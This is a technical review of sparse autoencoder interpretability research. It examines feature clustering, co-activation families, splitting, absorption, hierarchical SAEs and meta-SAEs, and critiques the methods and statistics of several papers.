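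In the same comparison, the fitted slope for the decoder directions at layer 12 is −0.47, so the variance along the hundredth direction is about a ninth of that along the first. If the variance of the activations themselves is spread more evenly, some of this unevenness probably comes from how the SAE distributes its features. Training several SAEs on the same activations would show how much of the match depends on the SAE, and controls with an untrained network would help isolate what Gemma has learned.

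### Word length and the search for analogies

Li and colleagues also looked for relations between features. In a well-known example, the step from "man" to "woman" is roughly the same as the step from "king" to "queen", so the four vectors form a parallelogram. If the steps are parallel but differ in length, the vectors form a trapezoid.

To find such shapes, the team computed the differences between pairs of vectors and clustered these differences with k-means. Each cluster should correspond to one relation, such as the step from a country to its capital. When they applied this method to SAE features, they found mostly noise.

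To see why, Li and colleagues examined Gemma's activations for pairs of words with known relations. At layer 0, the differences between paired words' activations varied most along a direction that mainly tracked the difference in length between the words' last tokens. Such a direction, which they call a distractor, can easily hide a relation. Vienna has one letter fewer than Austria, but Bern has seven fewer than Switzerland, so a direction that tracks length makes the two country-to-capital differences less alike. The journal version adds that some distractors had no clear linguistic meaning.

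They removed the distractors with linear discriminant analysis, which keeps the directions in which known groups differ most relative to the variation within each group. This made the clusters much tighter and the trapezoids more regular. But the method uses the relation labels to choose directions that give tight clusters, and with many dimensions and few word pairs, it can do this even for random labels. A better test would fit the projection on some word pairs and check it on others, or repeat the procedure with shuffled labels.

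The improved trapezoids also come from activations for chosen words, and the paper does not show the same improvement for SAE features. This is good evidence that an irrelevant property can dominate a comparison between vectors, but weak evidence that SAE features form analogies. The abstract presents these shapes as part of the structure of SAE features, but the journal version's conclusion states only that removing distractors may reveal them.

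### Are the middle layers more clustered?

Li and colleagues also tried to measure how clustered the decoder directions are at each layer. They reduced the directions to 100 principal components and estimated the entropy $H$ of the resulting cloud from the distances between near neighbours. Entropy is lower when the points crowd into a few dense regions. A Gaussian cloud, which has a single smooth centre and no separate clusters, has the highest entropy possible for a given covariance. The team defined

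$$\text{clustering entropy}=H_{\mathrm{gauss}}-H,$$

so a higher value should mean more structure.

Their description of the results contradicts this definition. They write that the features are strongly clustered, particularly in the middle layers, but also that clustering entropy is lower there, which by their definition means less clustering. The journal version keeps both statements and treats them as consistent. Perhaps the plot shows $H$ instead of the difference, in which case lower values would mean more clustering. Otherwise, the claim about the middle layers is reversed.

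The printed formula for the Gaussian entropy also has an error. For variances $\lambda_i$ along $d$ principal components, the correct formula is

$$H_{\mathrm{gauss}}=\frac d2\big(1+\log 2\pi\big)+\frac12\sum_{i=1}^{d}\log\lambda_i,$$

but Li and colleagues omit the last $\tfrac12$. The decoder directions have length one, so their 100 largest variances add up to at most 1 and the sum of the logarithms is at most −460. The printed formula therefore makes $H_{\mathrm{gauss}}$ too low by at least 230, and the size of the error differs between layers. If the mistake is only in print, the plot is unaffected. If it is also in the code, it could change which layers appear most clustered.

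Any departure from a Gaussian shape lowers the entropy, including a few outliers, so even a correct calculation would not measure clusters specifically. Entropy estimates from neighbour distances are also unreliable in 100 dimensions with only 16,384 points. A fairer comparison would draw the same number of points from a Gaussian with the same covariance, estimate both entropies with the same method, and look for clusters directly in the layers where the two entropies differ most.

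## Feature families in scientific abstracts

Each lobe in Gemma contains thousands of features in no particular order. In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) used co-activation to look for much smaller feature families, each with a broad parent feature and several narrower child features.

### One embedding per abstract

The team studied text embeddings instead of a language model's activations. An OpenAI model turned each paper's abstract into one vector of 1,536 numbers. The abstracts came from 272,000 astrophysics papers and 153,000 machine learning papers, and the team trained separate TopK SAEs for each field. They concentrated on three SAE sizes: 3,072 features with 16 firing per abstract, 6,144 with 32, and 9,216 with 64.

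Each abstract has a single embedding, so two features co-activate when they fire on the same abstract. Co-activation therefore mostly measures which topics scientists combine in one paper. A feature for a telescope and a feature for a type of galaxy may fire together just because astronomers often observe such galaxies with that telescope.

GPT-4o described each feature from the five abstracts where the feature fired most strongly and some where it did not fire. A smaller model, GPT-4o mini, then predicted from the description whether the feature would fire on six other abstracts, three where it did and three where it did not. The team scored the predictions by their correlation with the truth and by F1, which is high only if the model finds most of the abstracts where the feature fires and raises few false alarms. Only features that scored at least 0.8 on both measures could join a family.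 With six test abstracts per feature, which features pass depends partly on luck.

### From counts to a family

Let $f_i$ be the number of abstracts on which feature $i$ fires, and $C_{ij}$ the number on which $i$ and $j$ both fire. The team divided one by the other:

$$C^{\mathrm{norm}}_{ij}=\frac{C_{ij}}{f_i+\epsilon}$$

The tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The result is the share of feature $i$'s abstracts on which $j$ also fires, and the team kept only links above 0.1.

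The "Machine Learning" family in the largest astronomy dictionary has eight features, which cover deep learning, generative adversarial networks (GANs), transformers, artificial neural networks, artificial intelligence, automation, Gaussian processes and regression. Three of them can illustrate the steps, with invented counts. Suppose the deep learning feature fires on 3,000 abstracts, the GAN feature on 300 and the transformer feature on 200. Deep learning and GANs share 180 abstracts, which is 0.6 of the GAN abstracts but only 0.06 of the deep learning ones, so the link passes only when measured as a share of the GAN abstracts. Transformers share 90 abstracts with deep learning (0.45 of the transformer abstracts) and 36 with GANs (0.18).

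The next step builds a maximum spanning tree, the set of links with the greatest total weight that connects the features without forming a loop. One way to build it is to add links from strongest to weakest, skipping any that would close a loop. The tree needs a single weight per pair, but the published description doesn't specify how to combine two unequal shares. Taking the larger share gives the overlap coefficient from the Gemma comparison. In the example, the tree includes the links of 0.6 and 0.45 but not the link of 0.18, which would complete a triangle.

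The algorithm then points each remaining link from the feature that fires more often to the one that fires less often, so the deep learning feature points to both the GAN and transformer features. A feature with no link pointing to it is a root. Starting from each root, the algorithm follows the links and collects every feature it reaches. These features form a family, with sub-families further down. A feature can belong to two families if it has two neighbours in the tree that fire more often than it does.

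Because the tree discards many links, the team removed the parent features, rebuilt the tree from the remaining features and collected families again, for three rounds in total. Removing the deep learning feature restores the link between the GAN and transformer features. These two then form a family with GANs as the parent, because the GAN feature fires on 300 abstracts and the transformer feature on 200, although a transformer is not a kind of GAN.

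Finally, the team treated two families as duplicates if their shared members made up more than 60% of their combined members. The new pair and the first family share two of their three combined members, so the pair counts as a duplicate. If the first family had all eight members, the overlap would be 25% and the false family would remain.

### How well the families scored

O'Neill and colleagues report what share of features the families cover, but not how many families there are. Depending on the dictionary, 23% to 41% of features belong to a "clean" family, one that scores at least 0.8 on both measures. In the largest astronomy dictionary the share is 24%. If this refers to all 9,216 features, about 2,200 are in clean families. At the median size of seven, that suggests roughly 300 clean families, or more if many overlap.

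To score a family, GPT-4o summarised its members' descriptions and used the summary to predict which abstracts would activate the family. The positive examples came from across the children's activations.

| Dictionary | Family size | F1 | Correlation | Parent-child ratio | Block ratio, counts | Block ratio, strengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astronomy, 3,072 | 6 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 10.99 | 5.13 | 5.47 |
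| Astronomy, 6,144 | 6 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 11.75 | 4.72 | 5.87 |
| Astronomy, 9,216 | 7 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 6.87 | 2.00 | 3.05 |
| Machine learning, 3,072 | 5 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 2.44 | 8.35 | 0.89 |
| Machine learning, 6,144 | 5 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 3.50 | 7.33 | 1.07 |
| Machine learning, 9,216 | 7 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 1.22 | 1.78 | 2.57 |

Most of these values are medians over families. Every member had a correlation of at least 0.8 with its own description, so summarizing a family loses some accuracy. If half the test abstracts activate the family, a model that always answers "yes" gets an F1 of 0.67, so 0.73 is only a small improvement.

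The scores show that one short description can often cover a family. They don't show whether the family has a parent, because a flat group of near-synonyms could score just as well. O'Neill and colleagues also don't compare the scores with those of other groups of the same size, such as a feature and its five nearest neighbours by direction. They do show some low-scoring families, which they call mostly spurious.

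### How block-diagonal the matrix is

If the families are real clusters, sorting the co-activation matrix by family should produce blocks of high values along the diagonal. The team expected these blocks to be sparse, because child features would fire with their parent but rarely with each other. *Sparse Autoencoders for Dense Text Embeddings Reveal Hierarchical Feature Sub-Structure* (Ye, O'Neill and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up workshop paper, presents this "sparse block diagonal" as a main result.

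The block ratio in the table is the average value inside the blocks divided by the average outside them. For counts of joint firing, it is between 4.7 and 8.4 in the four smaller dictionaries but about 2 in the largest ones. Weighting each joint firing by strength removes the blocks in the two smaller machine learning dictionaries, where the ratios are 0.89 and 1.07.

Some of this ratio comes from the way the algorithm builds families. A family of $s$ features has $s(s-1)$ ordered pairs, and at least $s-1$ have a normalised value above 0.1, because the algorithm discards weaker links. The average inside the family is therefore at least $0.1/s$, or 1.4% for seven features. In the largest dictionaries, 64 of 9,216 features fire on each abstract, so the average feature fires on 0.69% of abstracts. The average value for unrelated pairs is about the same. Building families this way is therefore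 enough to give a ratio of about 2, as high as the reported ratios.

The same calculation gives 3.2 for astronomy and 3.8 for machine learning in the smaller dictionaries, where the reported ratios are clearly higher. The estimate is rough because features in families may fire more often than average and the team may have used raw counts. But it suggests that the smaller dictionaries have blocks beyond those the method guarantees, while the evidence for such blocks in the largest dictionaries is weak.

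### No matching blocks in the decoder directions

O'Neill and colleagues also looked for clusters in the decoder directions. They reordered the decoder matrix and its singular vectors using a one-dimensional UMAP and an algorithm that moves large entries towards the diagonal. Neither method revealed meaningful blocks.

This doesn't rule out similar directions within a family, because the team did not sort the directions by family. A simpler test would compare the average cosine similarity within families with the average between families.

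The directions of a parent and its child may also have little similarity, because the SAE adds them when both features fire, so the child only has to supply what the parent lacks. If the parent already contributes "deep learning", the GAN feature can point in a perpendicular direction that contains only what is specific to GANs. By contrast, features produced by feature splitting fire in place of one another and tend to have similar directions. Grouping by co-activation and grouping by direction may therefore find different kinds of family.

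In these dictionaries, how closely two features' directions match can also mislead about how close their meanings are. The team compared the astronomy and machine learning SAEs and found ten pairs of features with cosines above 0.95 but little overlap in meaning. One pair matches "Substructure in dark matter and galaxies" with "Subgraphs and their representations", which are similar only in wording. Yet the two features for GANs, one from each field, have a cosine of only 0.61.

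That GAN match comes from a check on the "Machine Learning" family. For each of its eight members, the team found the closest feature in the machine learning SAE and swapped in that feature's description. The correlation with the astronomy feature's firing fell by only 0.07 on average. This is decent evidence that the individual concepts reappear in a separately trained dictionary. It doesn't show whether they also form a family there, which the team could test by checking if the eight matches share a parent.

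### When a frequent feature looks like a parent

A spanning tree exists for any connected set of links, whether or not the data has a hierarchy. This method directs the arrows only by how often features fire, so a root is a feature that fires more often than its neighbours in the tree.

Suppose every feature fires independently of the others. The share of feature $i$'s abstracts on which $j$ also fires is then $j$'s overall frequency, so every other feature has its strongest link to the most frequent feature. If that feature fires on more than 10% of abstracts, its links to nearly all the others pass the threshold, and it becomes the parent of one very large family even though the features are unrelated.

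The threshold gives some protection against this. For a parent that fires on 0.69% of abstracts, a link of 10% is more than 14 times the chance level. But parents by construction fire more often than their children, and for a parent that fires on 5% of abstracts, the same link is only twice the chance level.

The parent-child ratio in the table seems to address the problem. It divides the average co-activation between a parent and its children by the average between two children, and O'Neill and colleagues take high values as a sign of hierarchy. But suppose the parent fires on a share $P$ of abstracts and each child on a share $q$. If all the features are independent, the ratio is

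$$\frac{Pq}{q^2}=\frac{P}{q}.$$

Now suppose the hierarchy is perfect, so that each child fires only where the parent fires, and that the children are independent of each other within those abstracts. A parent and child then share $q$ of all abstracts, two children share $P(q/P)^2=q^2/P$, and the ratio is

$$\frac{q}{q^2/P}=\frac{P}{q}.$$

The two cases give the same number, so a ratio of 11 may mean only that the parents fire 11 times as often as their children. The ratio would exceed $P/q$ only if the children fired together less often than chance predicts. The published table does not list the frequencies needed to check this.

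The low ratios are more informative because they suggest that a family can be easy to describe without having much of a hierarchy. In the largest machine learning dictionary the ratio is 1.22, so children fire together almost as often as they fire with their parent, contrary to the expected pattern. Yet this dictionary has the best-scoring families in its field and the largest share of features in clean families, at 41%. Across families in one of the largest dictionaries, the rank correlation between the parent-child ratio and interpretability is only 0.22.

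The requirement for a child is also weak. *A is for Absorption* (2024) uses a strict definition of hierarchy, in which the parent fires whenever the child does. A threshold of 0.1 lets a feature count as a child even if the parent is inactive on almost 90% of the abstracts where the child fires. O'Neill and colleagues' plots suggest that this matters. When they projected the embeddings using only one family's features, they saw lines of points from abstracts on which a single member fired. In a strict hierarchy only the parent could fire alone, so each family would have one such line. Feature absorption could explain some of the extra lines, because it stops a parent from firing where its concept is present.

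The block ratios are better evidence that the features in a family are related. If families have a similar mix of frequent and rare features, independent firing gives a ratio of about 1 or less, so frequency alone would not produce values of 5 or 8. But the ratios show only that members fire together, not which member is the broader concept. For the telescope and the galaxy type, whichever feature fires on more abstracts would become the parent, even though neither is a special case of the other.

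O'Neill and colleagues also tested whether families are useful for search. They raised or lowered all of a family's features in the embedding of a search query, then gave a language model the new results and asked it to choose which of five descriptions matched the change. Families did about as well as single features, but they did better than having a language model rewrite the query only when the features were lowered. This shows that a family can be used to adjust search results. Changing the parent and the children separately would have shown whether the parent has a special role.

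One direct check on the hierarchy is to measure, for each link, how often the parent fires when the child does and how far this exceeds the parent's overall frequency. Another is to shuffle the firings, keeping each feature's frequency and the number of features per abstract, and rerun the whole algorithm. The team itself suggests comparing features and families with the Unified Astronomy Thesaurus. The thesaurus arranges its terms from broad to narrow, so this comparison could test the direction of the arrows as well as the membership of the groups.

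### Later work on co-activation graphs

Newer studies of language model SAEs address parts of the problem. *Conditional Dependence Structure in Sparse Autoencoder Features* (ICML 2026) predicts each feature from the others, with a penalty that sets most of the weights to zero. It links two features only if one helps predict the other once the rest are known, so a feature that fires often but independently gains no links from its frequency. The method also compares the links with a null model based on resampling.

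The method produces sparse graphs when applied to Gemma Scope SAEs. These graphs are stable under resampling and have many neighbourhoods of related features. Conditional dependence is a much stronger basis for a link than a fixed threshold of 0.1, but it is symmetric, so it cannot identify which feature is the parent.

In *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features*, Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve (2026) filter the dictionary before they build a co-occurrence graph. They keep only features specific to one subject, which they identify partly by comparing how features activate on different texts. Removing generic features should remove some of the most likely false parents, though a feature that activates often within the subject could still become one.

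The best evidence that co-activation groups affect a model's output comes from Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*. They used a handful of prompts to find groups of co-activating features for concepts, such as particular countries, and relations, such as "capital city". Removing a group changed the model's answers predictably, and amplifying it produced counterfactual answers. Amplifying a concept group and a relation group together changed both parts of the answer. These experiments test what a group does inside a language model, which the search experiment on abstracts could not, but they don't test whether one feature in the group is broader than the others.

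*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) and *From Atoms to Trees* (2026) build the hierarchy into the SAE itself instead of inferring parent features from frequencies after training.

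## Hierarchies of features and features built from shared parts

In the families from scientific abstracts, a feature became a parent because it fired more often than its neighbours. A true parent should also fire whenever one of its children does. Feature splitting and feature absorption often prevent this, and they change which clusters an analyst finds.

### One letter, two features

*A is for Absorption* reports a simple case of splitting in a Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 features. The SAE has two features for tokens that start with L, one for the lowercase letter and one for the capital. To detect such cases, the researchers trained a linear classifier that could use only the $k$ most useful features. They counted a split when allowing one more feature raised the classifier's F1 score by more than 0.03. For L, the score jumped when a second feature was allowed, while for N it hardly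 changed.

As in the idealised model of splitting described earlier, grouping by direction will probably put these two features together, while grouping by co-activation on single tokens will separate them.

Splitting also affects cluster size. The three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet had one, two and eleven San Francisco features. With a minimum cluster size of three, as in the HDBSCAN maps of GPT-2, these features could form a cluster only in the largest dictionary. The model is the same in all three cases, so whether a cluster exists can depend on how finely the SAE divides a concept.

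### Why the feature for S misses "short"

Absorption is harder to notice than splitting, which leaves features that are easy to recognise. In another Gemma Scope SAE, from layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, one feature looks like a detector for tokens that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It fires on most such tokens but not on "short", where a second feature that responds to forms of that word fires instead.

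The "short" feature's direction has a cosine of 0.12 with the direction for an initial S, about a fifth of the general feature's. But it fires about five times as strongly on "short" as the general feature does on other words, so the two contribute about the same amount of the S direction. The researchers asked Gemma for the first letter of "short" and removed one feature at a time. Removing the "short" feature did by far the most damage to the correct answer. After they took the S component out of that feature's direction, removing the feature no longer had a significant effect.

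Absorption happens because the SAE is trained to keep few features active. Without absorption, two features must fire on "short", one for the word and one for its first letter. If the word's direction already contains the letter, only the word's feature needs to fire. A toy experiment with four perpendicular concepts confirms this. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When the second occurred only together with the first, the first feature stopped firing on inputs that contained both, and the second feature's direction became the sum of the two concepts.

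The researchers measured absorption for all 26 letters as

$$\text{absorption rate}=\frac{\text{tokens where another feature has absorbed the letter}}{\text{tokens where a linear probe detects the letter}}.$$

A token counts as absorbed only if every general feature for the letter is inactive and a single other feature, aligned with the letter's direction, clearly has the largest effect on the model's answer. This criterion probably underestimates absorption because it misses cases where several features share that effect. Even so, absorption occurred in every SAE tested, and the rate was higher in SAEs with larger dictionaries or fewer active features.

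In the idealised case described earlier, absorption raised the cosine between the general and the specific feature to 0.71, but the effect is much harder to see in the real case. Suppose many S words have their own features, each with a cosine of 0.12 to the S direction. That shared component adds only about 0.014 to the cosine between any two of them, less than the typical scatter of 0.02 between random directions in Gemma. Clustering by direction would therefore fail to group these features, although the model depends on the shared component to spell the words. Clustering by co-activation would fail too, because the general feature does not fire where the specific ones do.

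### What a parent should do when its child fires

Several research groups now train SAEs that are meant to learn hierarchies. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) set out the conditions such a hierarchy should meet and tested six kinds of SAE on images. In their example, "tennis" is a parent with the children "tennis racket" and "tennis serve". A child may have several parents, but following the arrows from parent to child must never lead back to the start. Grandien and colleagues also drop any direct arrow between two concepts if a longer path of arrows already leads from one to the other.

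For an image $x$, let $a_f(x)$ be the strength with which feature $f$ fires and $A_f(x)$ be 1 if it fires and 0 if not. Let $e(x)$ be the image's embedding and $\mathrm{sim}$ the cosine. The starting point is a score for how alike the images are that activate a feature:

$$s_m(f)=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\tilde a_f(x_i)\,\tilde a_f(x_j)\,\mathrm{sim}\big(e(x_i),e(x_j)\big)}{\sum_{i,j}\tilde a_f(x_i)\,\tilde a_f(x_j)}$$

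where $\tilde a_f$ is the firing strength rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The other scores concern a parent $p$, a child $c$ and the set $C(p)$ of the parent's $n$ children.

| Requirement | In the tennis example | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | "Tennis" fires on images with something in common | $s_m$ |
| Hierarchical abstractness | "Tennis" is less specific than "tennis racket" | 1 if $s_m(p)<s_m(c)$, otherwise 0 |
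| Sibling similarity | Rackets and serves resemble each other | $\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\mathrm{sim}(\bar e_i,\bar e_j)$ |
| Activation implication | If "racket" fires, so does "tennis" | $P(A_p=1\mid A_c=1)$ |
| Activation dominance | "Tennis" fires at least as strongly as "serve" | $P(a_p\ge a_c\mid A_p=A_c=1)$ |
| Frequent refinement | If "tennis" fires, some child usually does too | $P(\text{a child fires}\mid A_p=1)$ |
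| Conditional correlation | "Tennis" fires more strongly when its children do | Rank correlation of $a_p$ and $\max_{c\in C(p)}a_c$ |

Here $\bar e_i$ is the weighted average embedding of the 20 images that activate child $i$ most strongly. The last score uses only images that activate at least one child.

Activation dominance should hold only on average. For example, a photograph may clearly show a racket but not whether the game is tennis or squash.

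The abstractness score treats a feature as abstract if its images differ from one another, so noise can look like abstractness. A noisy feature that fires on unrelated images also has a low $s_m$, so it would pass as the parent of almost any coherent feature. The opposite error occurs when the child is noisy, because the pair then fails even if the parent is a good one. Grandien and colleagues checked the score on the hand-built hierarchy of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, where it put 94% of parent-child pairs in the right order. This supports using the score on clean categories but doesn't test it on noisy ones.

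### Six kinds of SAE, mostly shallow trees

All six kinds of SAE had about 6,144 features, of which 64 could be active in the evaluation. The baseline was an ordinary TopK SAE, and two others were Matryoshka SAEs. One Matryoshka SAE learns to reconstruct its input with the strongest 64 features, then with the strongest 128, and so on up to the whole dictionary ("nested sparsity"). The other learns to reconstruct its input with only the first 96 features, then with the first 288, and so on ("nested dictionaries"). EWG-SAE applies different sparsity penalties to different groups of features. MP-SAE picks one feature at a time, subtracts its contribution and fits the next to what remains. H-SAE has a fixed tree of 361 parents with 16 children each.

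The team trained them on three networks' representations of captioned web images: CLIP, which learned from images paired with text; DINOv2, which learned from images alone; and Gemma 4 E2B, a multimodal language model. For CLIP and DINOv2, they used 500,000 images to build the graphs and another 500,000 to score them.

H-SAE comes with its own graph. For the others, the team drew an arrow from $p$ to $c$ if

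$$\frac{\sum_{x:\,A_p=A_c=1}a_c(x)}{\sum_{x:\,A_c=1}a_c(x)}\ge 0.9,$$

that is, if the parent was active for at least 90% of the child's total firing. This is far stricter than the threshold of 0.1 for the scientific abstracts. They also removed tiny hierarchies and features with an excessive number of children, which were often noise.

| SAE, trained on CLIP | Features in graph | Parents | Features at level 3 or deeper | Average overlap of siblings |
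|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 2,120 | 225 | 80 | 0.024 |
| EWG-SAE | 974 | 168 | 3 | 0.008 |
| Matryoshka, nested dictionaries | 1,012 | 99 | 2 | 0.023 |
| Matryoshka, nested sparsity | 3,341 | 1,372 | 1,147 | 0.320 |
| H-SAE | 6,137 | 361 | 0 | 0.000 |

MP-SAE is missing from the table because its graph was empty. It subtracts each feature's contribution before choosing the next one, which makes related features unlikely to fire together. The last column is the Jaccard coefficient from the Gemma comparison, which is the number of images that activate both siblings divided by the number that activate at least one.

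The ordinary TopK SAE did well on abstractness and sibling similarity, so its features can be arranged sensibly without special training. It did badly on dominance, conditional correlation and frequent refinement, and EWG-SAE was no better. Nested dictionaries improved the joint firing but produced features about as coherent as random sets of images. H-SAE's children fired consistently with their parents, as its design requires, but its abstractness score was close to zero, worse than the 0.5 expected from random ordering, because many children had no recognisable meaning.

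Nested sparsity gave the best overall result and the only deep graph. But about 1,700 of its features, half of the graph, had a sibling with an overlap above 0.5, and most of these were at the lower levels. Near-duplicates can easily pass the 90% test, so some of the extra depth may be one concept repeated. Refinement frequency also rises with depth, which near-duplicates would cause.

A high score on a single measure can also be misleading. The team did get a graph for MP-SAE by drawing the arrows in a different way. Its parents fired at least as strongly as their children in 94% of the cases where both fired, and its sibling similarity was 0.80, compared with 0.65 for random pairs of features. But only 3% of its arrows ran from the less specific feature to the more specific one. Sibling similarity also needs a baseline for each SAE, because random pairs of H-SAE features already score 0.85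 on CLIP.

The main trends were the same for all three image networks, which suggests that the training method matters more than the network for these scores. The content of a hierarchy may still depend on the network. In one CLIP example, a "pool" feature is the parent of features for swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards. Those scenes look very different, so the group almost certainly comes from the captions CLIP learned from. Another parent feature covers birds, but its children include angels, perhaps because of their wings.

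### Hard and soft absorption

The S feature that doesn't fire on "short" is an example of hard absorption. In an image SAE, a "tennis" feature would fail to fire on a picture of a racket. The 90% rule excludes such pairs, so hard absorption results in missing arrows rather than low scores. About two thirds of the TopK features are absent from the graph, though absorption may not explain every absence.

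Grandien and colleagues also describe a soft form, in which both features fire but a stronger child weakens the parent. A little algebra shows how this can happen. Let $g_p$ and $g_c$ be perpendicular directions for "tennis" and "racket", present with strengths $z_p$ and $z_c$. For any $\lambda$,

$$z_pg_p+z_cg_c=(z_p-\lambda z_c)\,g_p+z_c\,(g_c+\lambda g_p).$$

On the right, the racket feature's direction contains some tennis, so the tennis feature contributes less. If $z_p=z_c=1$, both features fire at strength 1 when $\lambda=0$. When $\lambda=0.5$, tennis fires at 0.5 and racket at 1.12, because racket's direction must have length one. When $\lambda=1$, tennis does not fire at all, so the absorption is hard rather than soft.

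The reconstruction is exact in all three cases. A TopK SAE limits only the number of active features, which is two for both $\lambda=0$ and $\lambda=0.5$, so it does not favour the solution without absorption ($\lambda=0$) over partial absorption. A penalty on total firing strength favours absorption, because the total falls from 2 to 1.62 to 1.41 as absorption increases.

With $\lambda=0.5$, the pair violates activation dominance, and the tennis feature weakens as the racket signal grows. The cosine between the two decoder directions rises from 0 to 0.45. A map of directions would therefore show the features as more closely related, even though their firing fits a hierarchy less well. The average conditional correlation was above zero for every SAE with a graph, but each SAE had many parents with a negative conditional correlation.

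Grandien and colleagues suggest letting more features be active in exchange for consistent firing. Consistency matters most for steering, where an experimenter wants a change to "tennis" to carry over to its child features. For browsing a dictionary, they consider coherent features and sensible links between features more important. They measure coherence with image embeddings rather than human judgment, so people might rank the hierarchies differently.

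### A second SAE trained on the first

Absorption mixes a general concept into the directions of specific ones. A meta-SAE tries to separate them again. It is an SAE whose training examples are the decoder directions of another SAE, so it approximates each feature's direction $d_i$ as a sum of a few shared parts:

$$d_i\approx b+\sum_m u_{im}\,q_m$$

Here $q_m$ is the direction of part $m$, $b$ is a constant vector, and most of the weights $u_{im}$ are zero. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained one with 2,304 parts on a 49,152-feature SAE from layer 8 of GPT-2 small. About four parts are active for each feature, so each part belongs to about 85 features on average.

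A feature for Albert Einstein breaks down into parts for science, famous people, astronomy, German words, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A rugby feature contains parts for sports, sports leagues, Ireland and words starting with R. The feature for the Android operating system combines parts for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

The parts explain 55.47% of the variance in the decoder directions. If the parts and the decoder directions were both random vectors, using four of the 2,304 parts for each direction would explain only about 5%, by a rough estimate. Training the parts would raise that figure, but is very unlikely to raise it to 55%, so the decoder directions share a good deal of structure.

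It is less clear how much of it requires overlapping parts. If splitting has produced many groups of similar features, a single part per group could explain much of the variance. The obvious comparison is k-means with 2,304 centres on the same directions, which Leask and colleagues do not report.

To test the interpretations, the researchers gave a language model the descriptions of a feature's parts and asked which of five feature descriptions matched. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 features, compared with 20% by chance. The four wrong options were random, so knowing the general subject would often be enough to pick the right one. The language model had also written each part's description from the features that contain that part, which can include the feature being tested. A harder test would use neighbouring features as the wrong options and leave the tested feature out when describing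 its parts.

Some evidence suggests that the parts affect the model's behaviour. In a small case study in 2024, the same team edited GPT-2's answers about Tokyo. Replacing the whole Tokyo feature with the Paris feature changed the country, language and currency together. A selected combination of parts made the model favour French and the euro while keeping Tokyo in Japan. The study covered only three cities and did not check whether the edits damaged the model's other abilities.

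### Einstein in a cluster, a tree and a sum of parts

Einstein belongs to several categories at once, which makes the differences between the methods easy to see.

K-means and other exclusive methods must put the Einstein feature in only one group. Its closest neighbours by direction in the same dictionary include features for physics, astronomers, famous scientists and philosophers, and Edison, so it would probably join a cluster of scientists. That cluster is easy to name and browse, but the result omits the German component and the capital E. A slightly different $K$ could also put Einstein among famous people instead.

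A strict tree has the same problem because it allows each feature only one parent. The graphs of Grandien and colleagues allow several, so Einstein could sit below both "scientists" and "Germans". But each arrow requires the parent to be active 90% of the time the child is. If the Einstein direction already contains the science and German parts, the SAE can leave the general features inactive, and the graph will lack those arrows. The Einstein direction can contain a capital E part in the same way that the "short" direction contains an S part. The meta-SAE can find these connections because it detects the general concept inside the specific feature's direction.

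Describing features by their shared parts keeps all of each feature's categories, but it doesn't sort the features into separate groups. The Einstein feature shares one part with features for German towns and another with features for planets, though the towns and planets may have nothing in common. The weights also don't show that "German" is a broader concept than "Einstein".

The sum is also incomplete. The six weights for Einstein range from 0.31 for science to 0.19 for the capital E. If the six parts are nearly perpendicular, together they account for only about 37% of the squared length of the feature's direction. The rest may be noise, or it may be whatever distinguishes Einstein from other German scientists.

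### Is there a right dictionary size?

Leask and colleagues call a set of features "canonical" if it is unique, complete and atomic (no feature can be broken down further). They argue that training ever larger SAEs is unlikely to produce such a set, and that researchers should choose a dictionary size to suit the task. Even changing the random seed yields partly different features, so the set an SAE learns is not unique.

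To test whether a dictionary of features is complete, they moved features between GPT-2 SAEs of different sizes, a method they call stitching. Adding a feature from a dictionary of 1,536 to one of 768 usually improved reconstruction if its cosine similarity with every existing feature was below 0.7. Above that, it usually made reconstruction worse because the same content was represented twice. The larger dictionary had 657 features without a close match in the smaller one, including one for "make sure". This is convincing evidence that the smaller dictionary is incomplete. But stitching always needs a larger dictionary for comparison, so it cannot rule out that a sufficiently large one would be complete.

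Features may not be atomic, because sparsity favours combinations. Six features are enough to represent three shapes in three colours, one per shape and one per colour, but a blue square then activates two of them. With nine features, one for each combination, it activates only one. The Einstein decomposition is consistent with this account, but it doesn't rule out an atomic part of the Einstein feature. The meta-SAE leaves 45% of the variance unexplained, and that remainder could include an atom specific to Einstein.

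*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* argues for the opposite expectation. It assumes that every activation is exactly a sparse sum of atoms. It proves that if the atoms also occur in enough different combinations, any smaller dictionary that still describes every activation must sometimes use at least twice as many active features. It also proves that larger SAEs, given a suitable number of active features, recover more of the atoms, starting with the most common.

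The researchers tested this on two text-embedding models with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-feature dictionaries had a match in every larger dictionary, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Dictionaries trained on different text shared 26% to 59% of their directions, compared with at most 15% for principal components.

Their most surprising result is that split features can reappear. The table tracks a feature for words that start with "a" and shows the share of words with each two-letter beginning that activate it.

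| Dictionary size | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 2,048 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 131,072 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

The proposed explanation compares learned features to molecules made of atoms. Suppose the network has atoms for "pet", "dog" and "cat". An SAE with room for one feature learns mostly "pet", with a little of each animal. With room for two, it learns "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", and no feature fires on all pets. With room for three, it can learn all three atoms.

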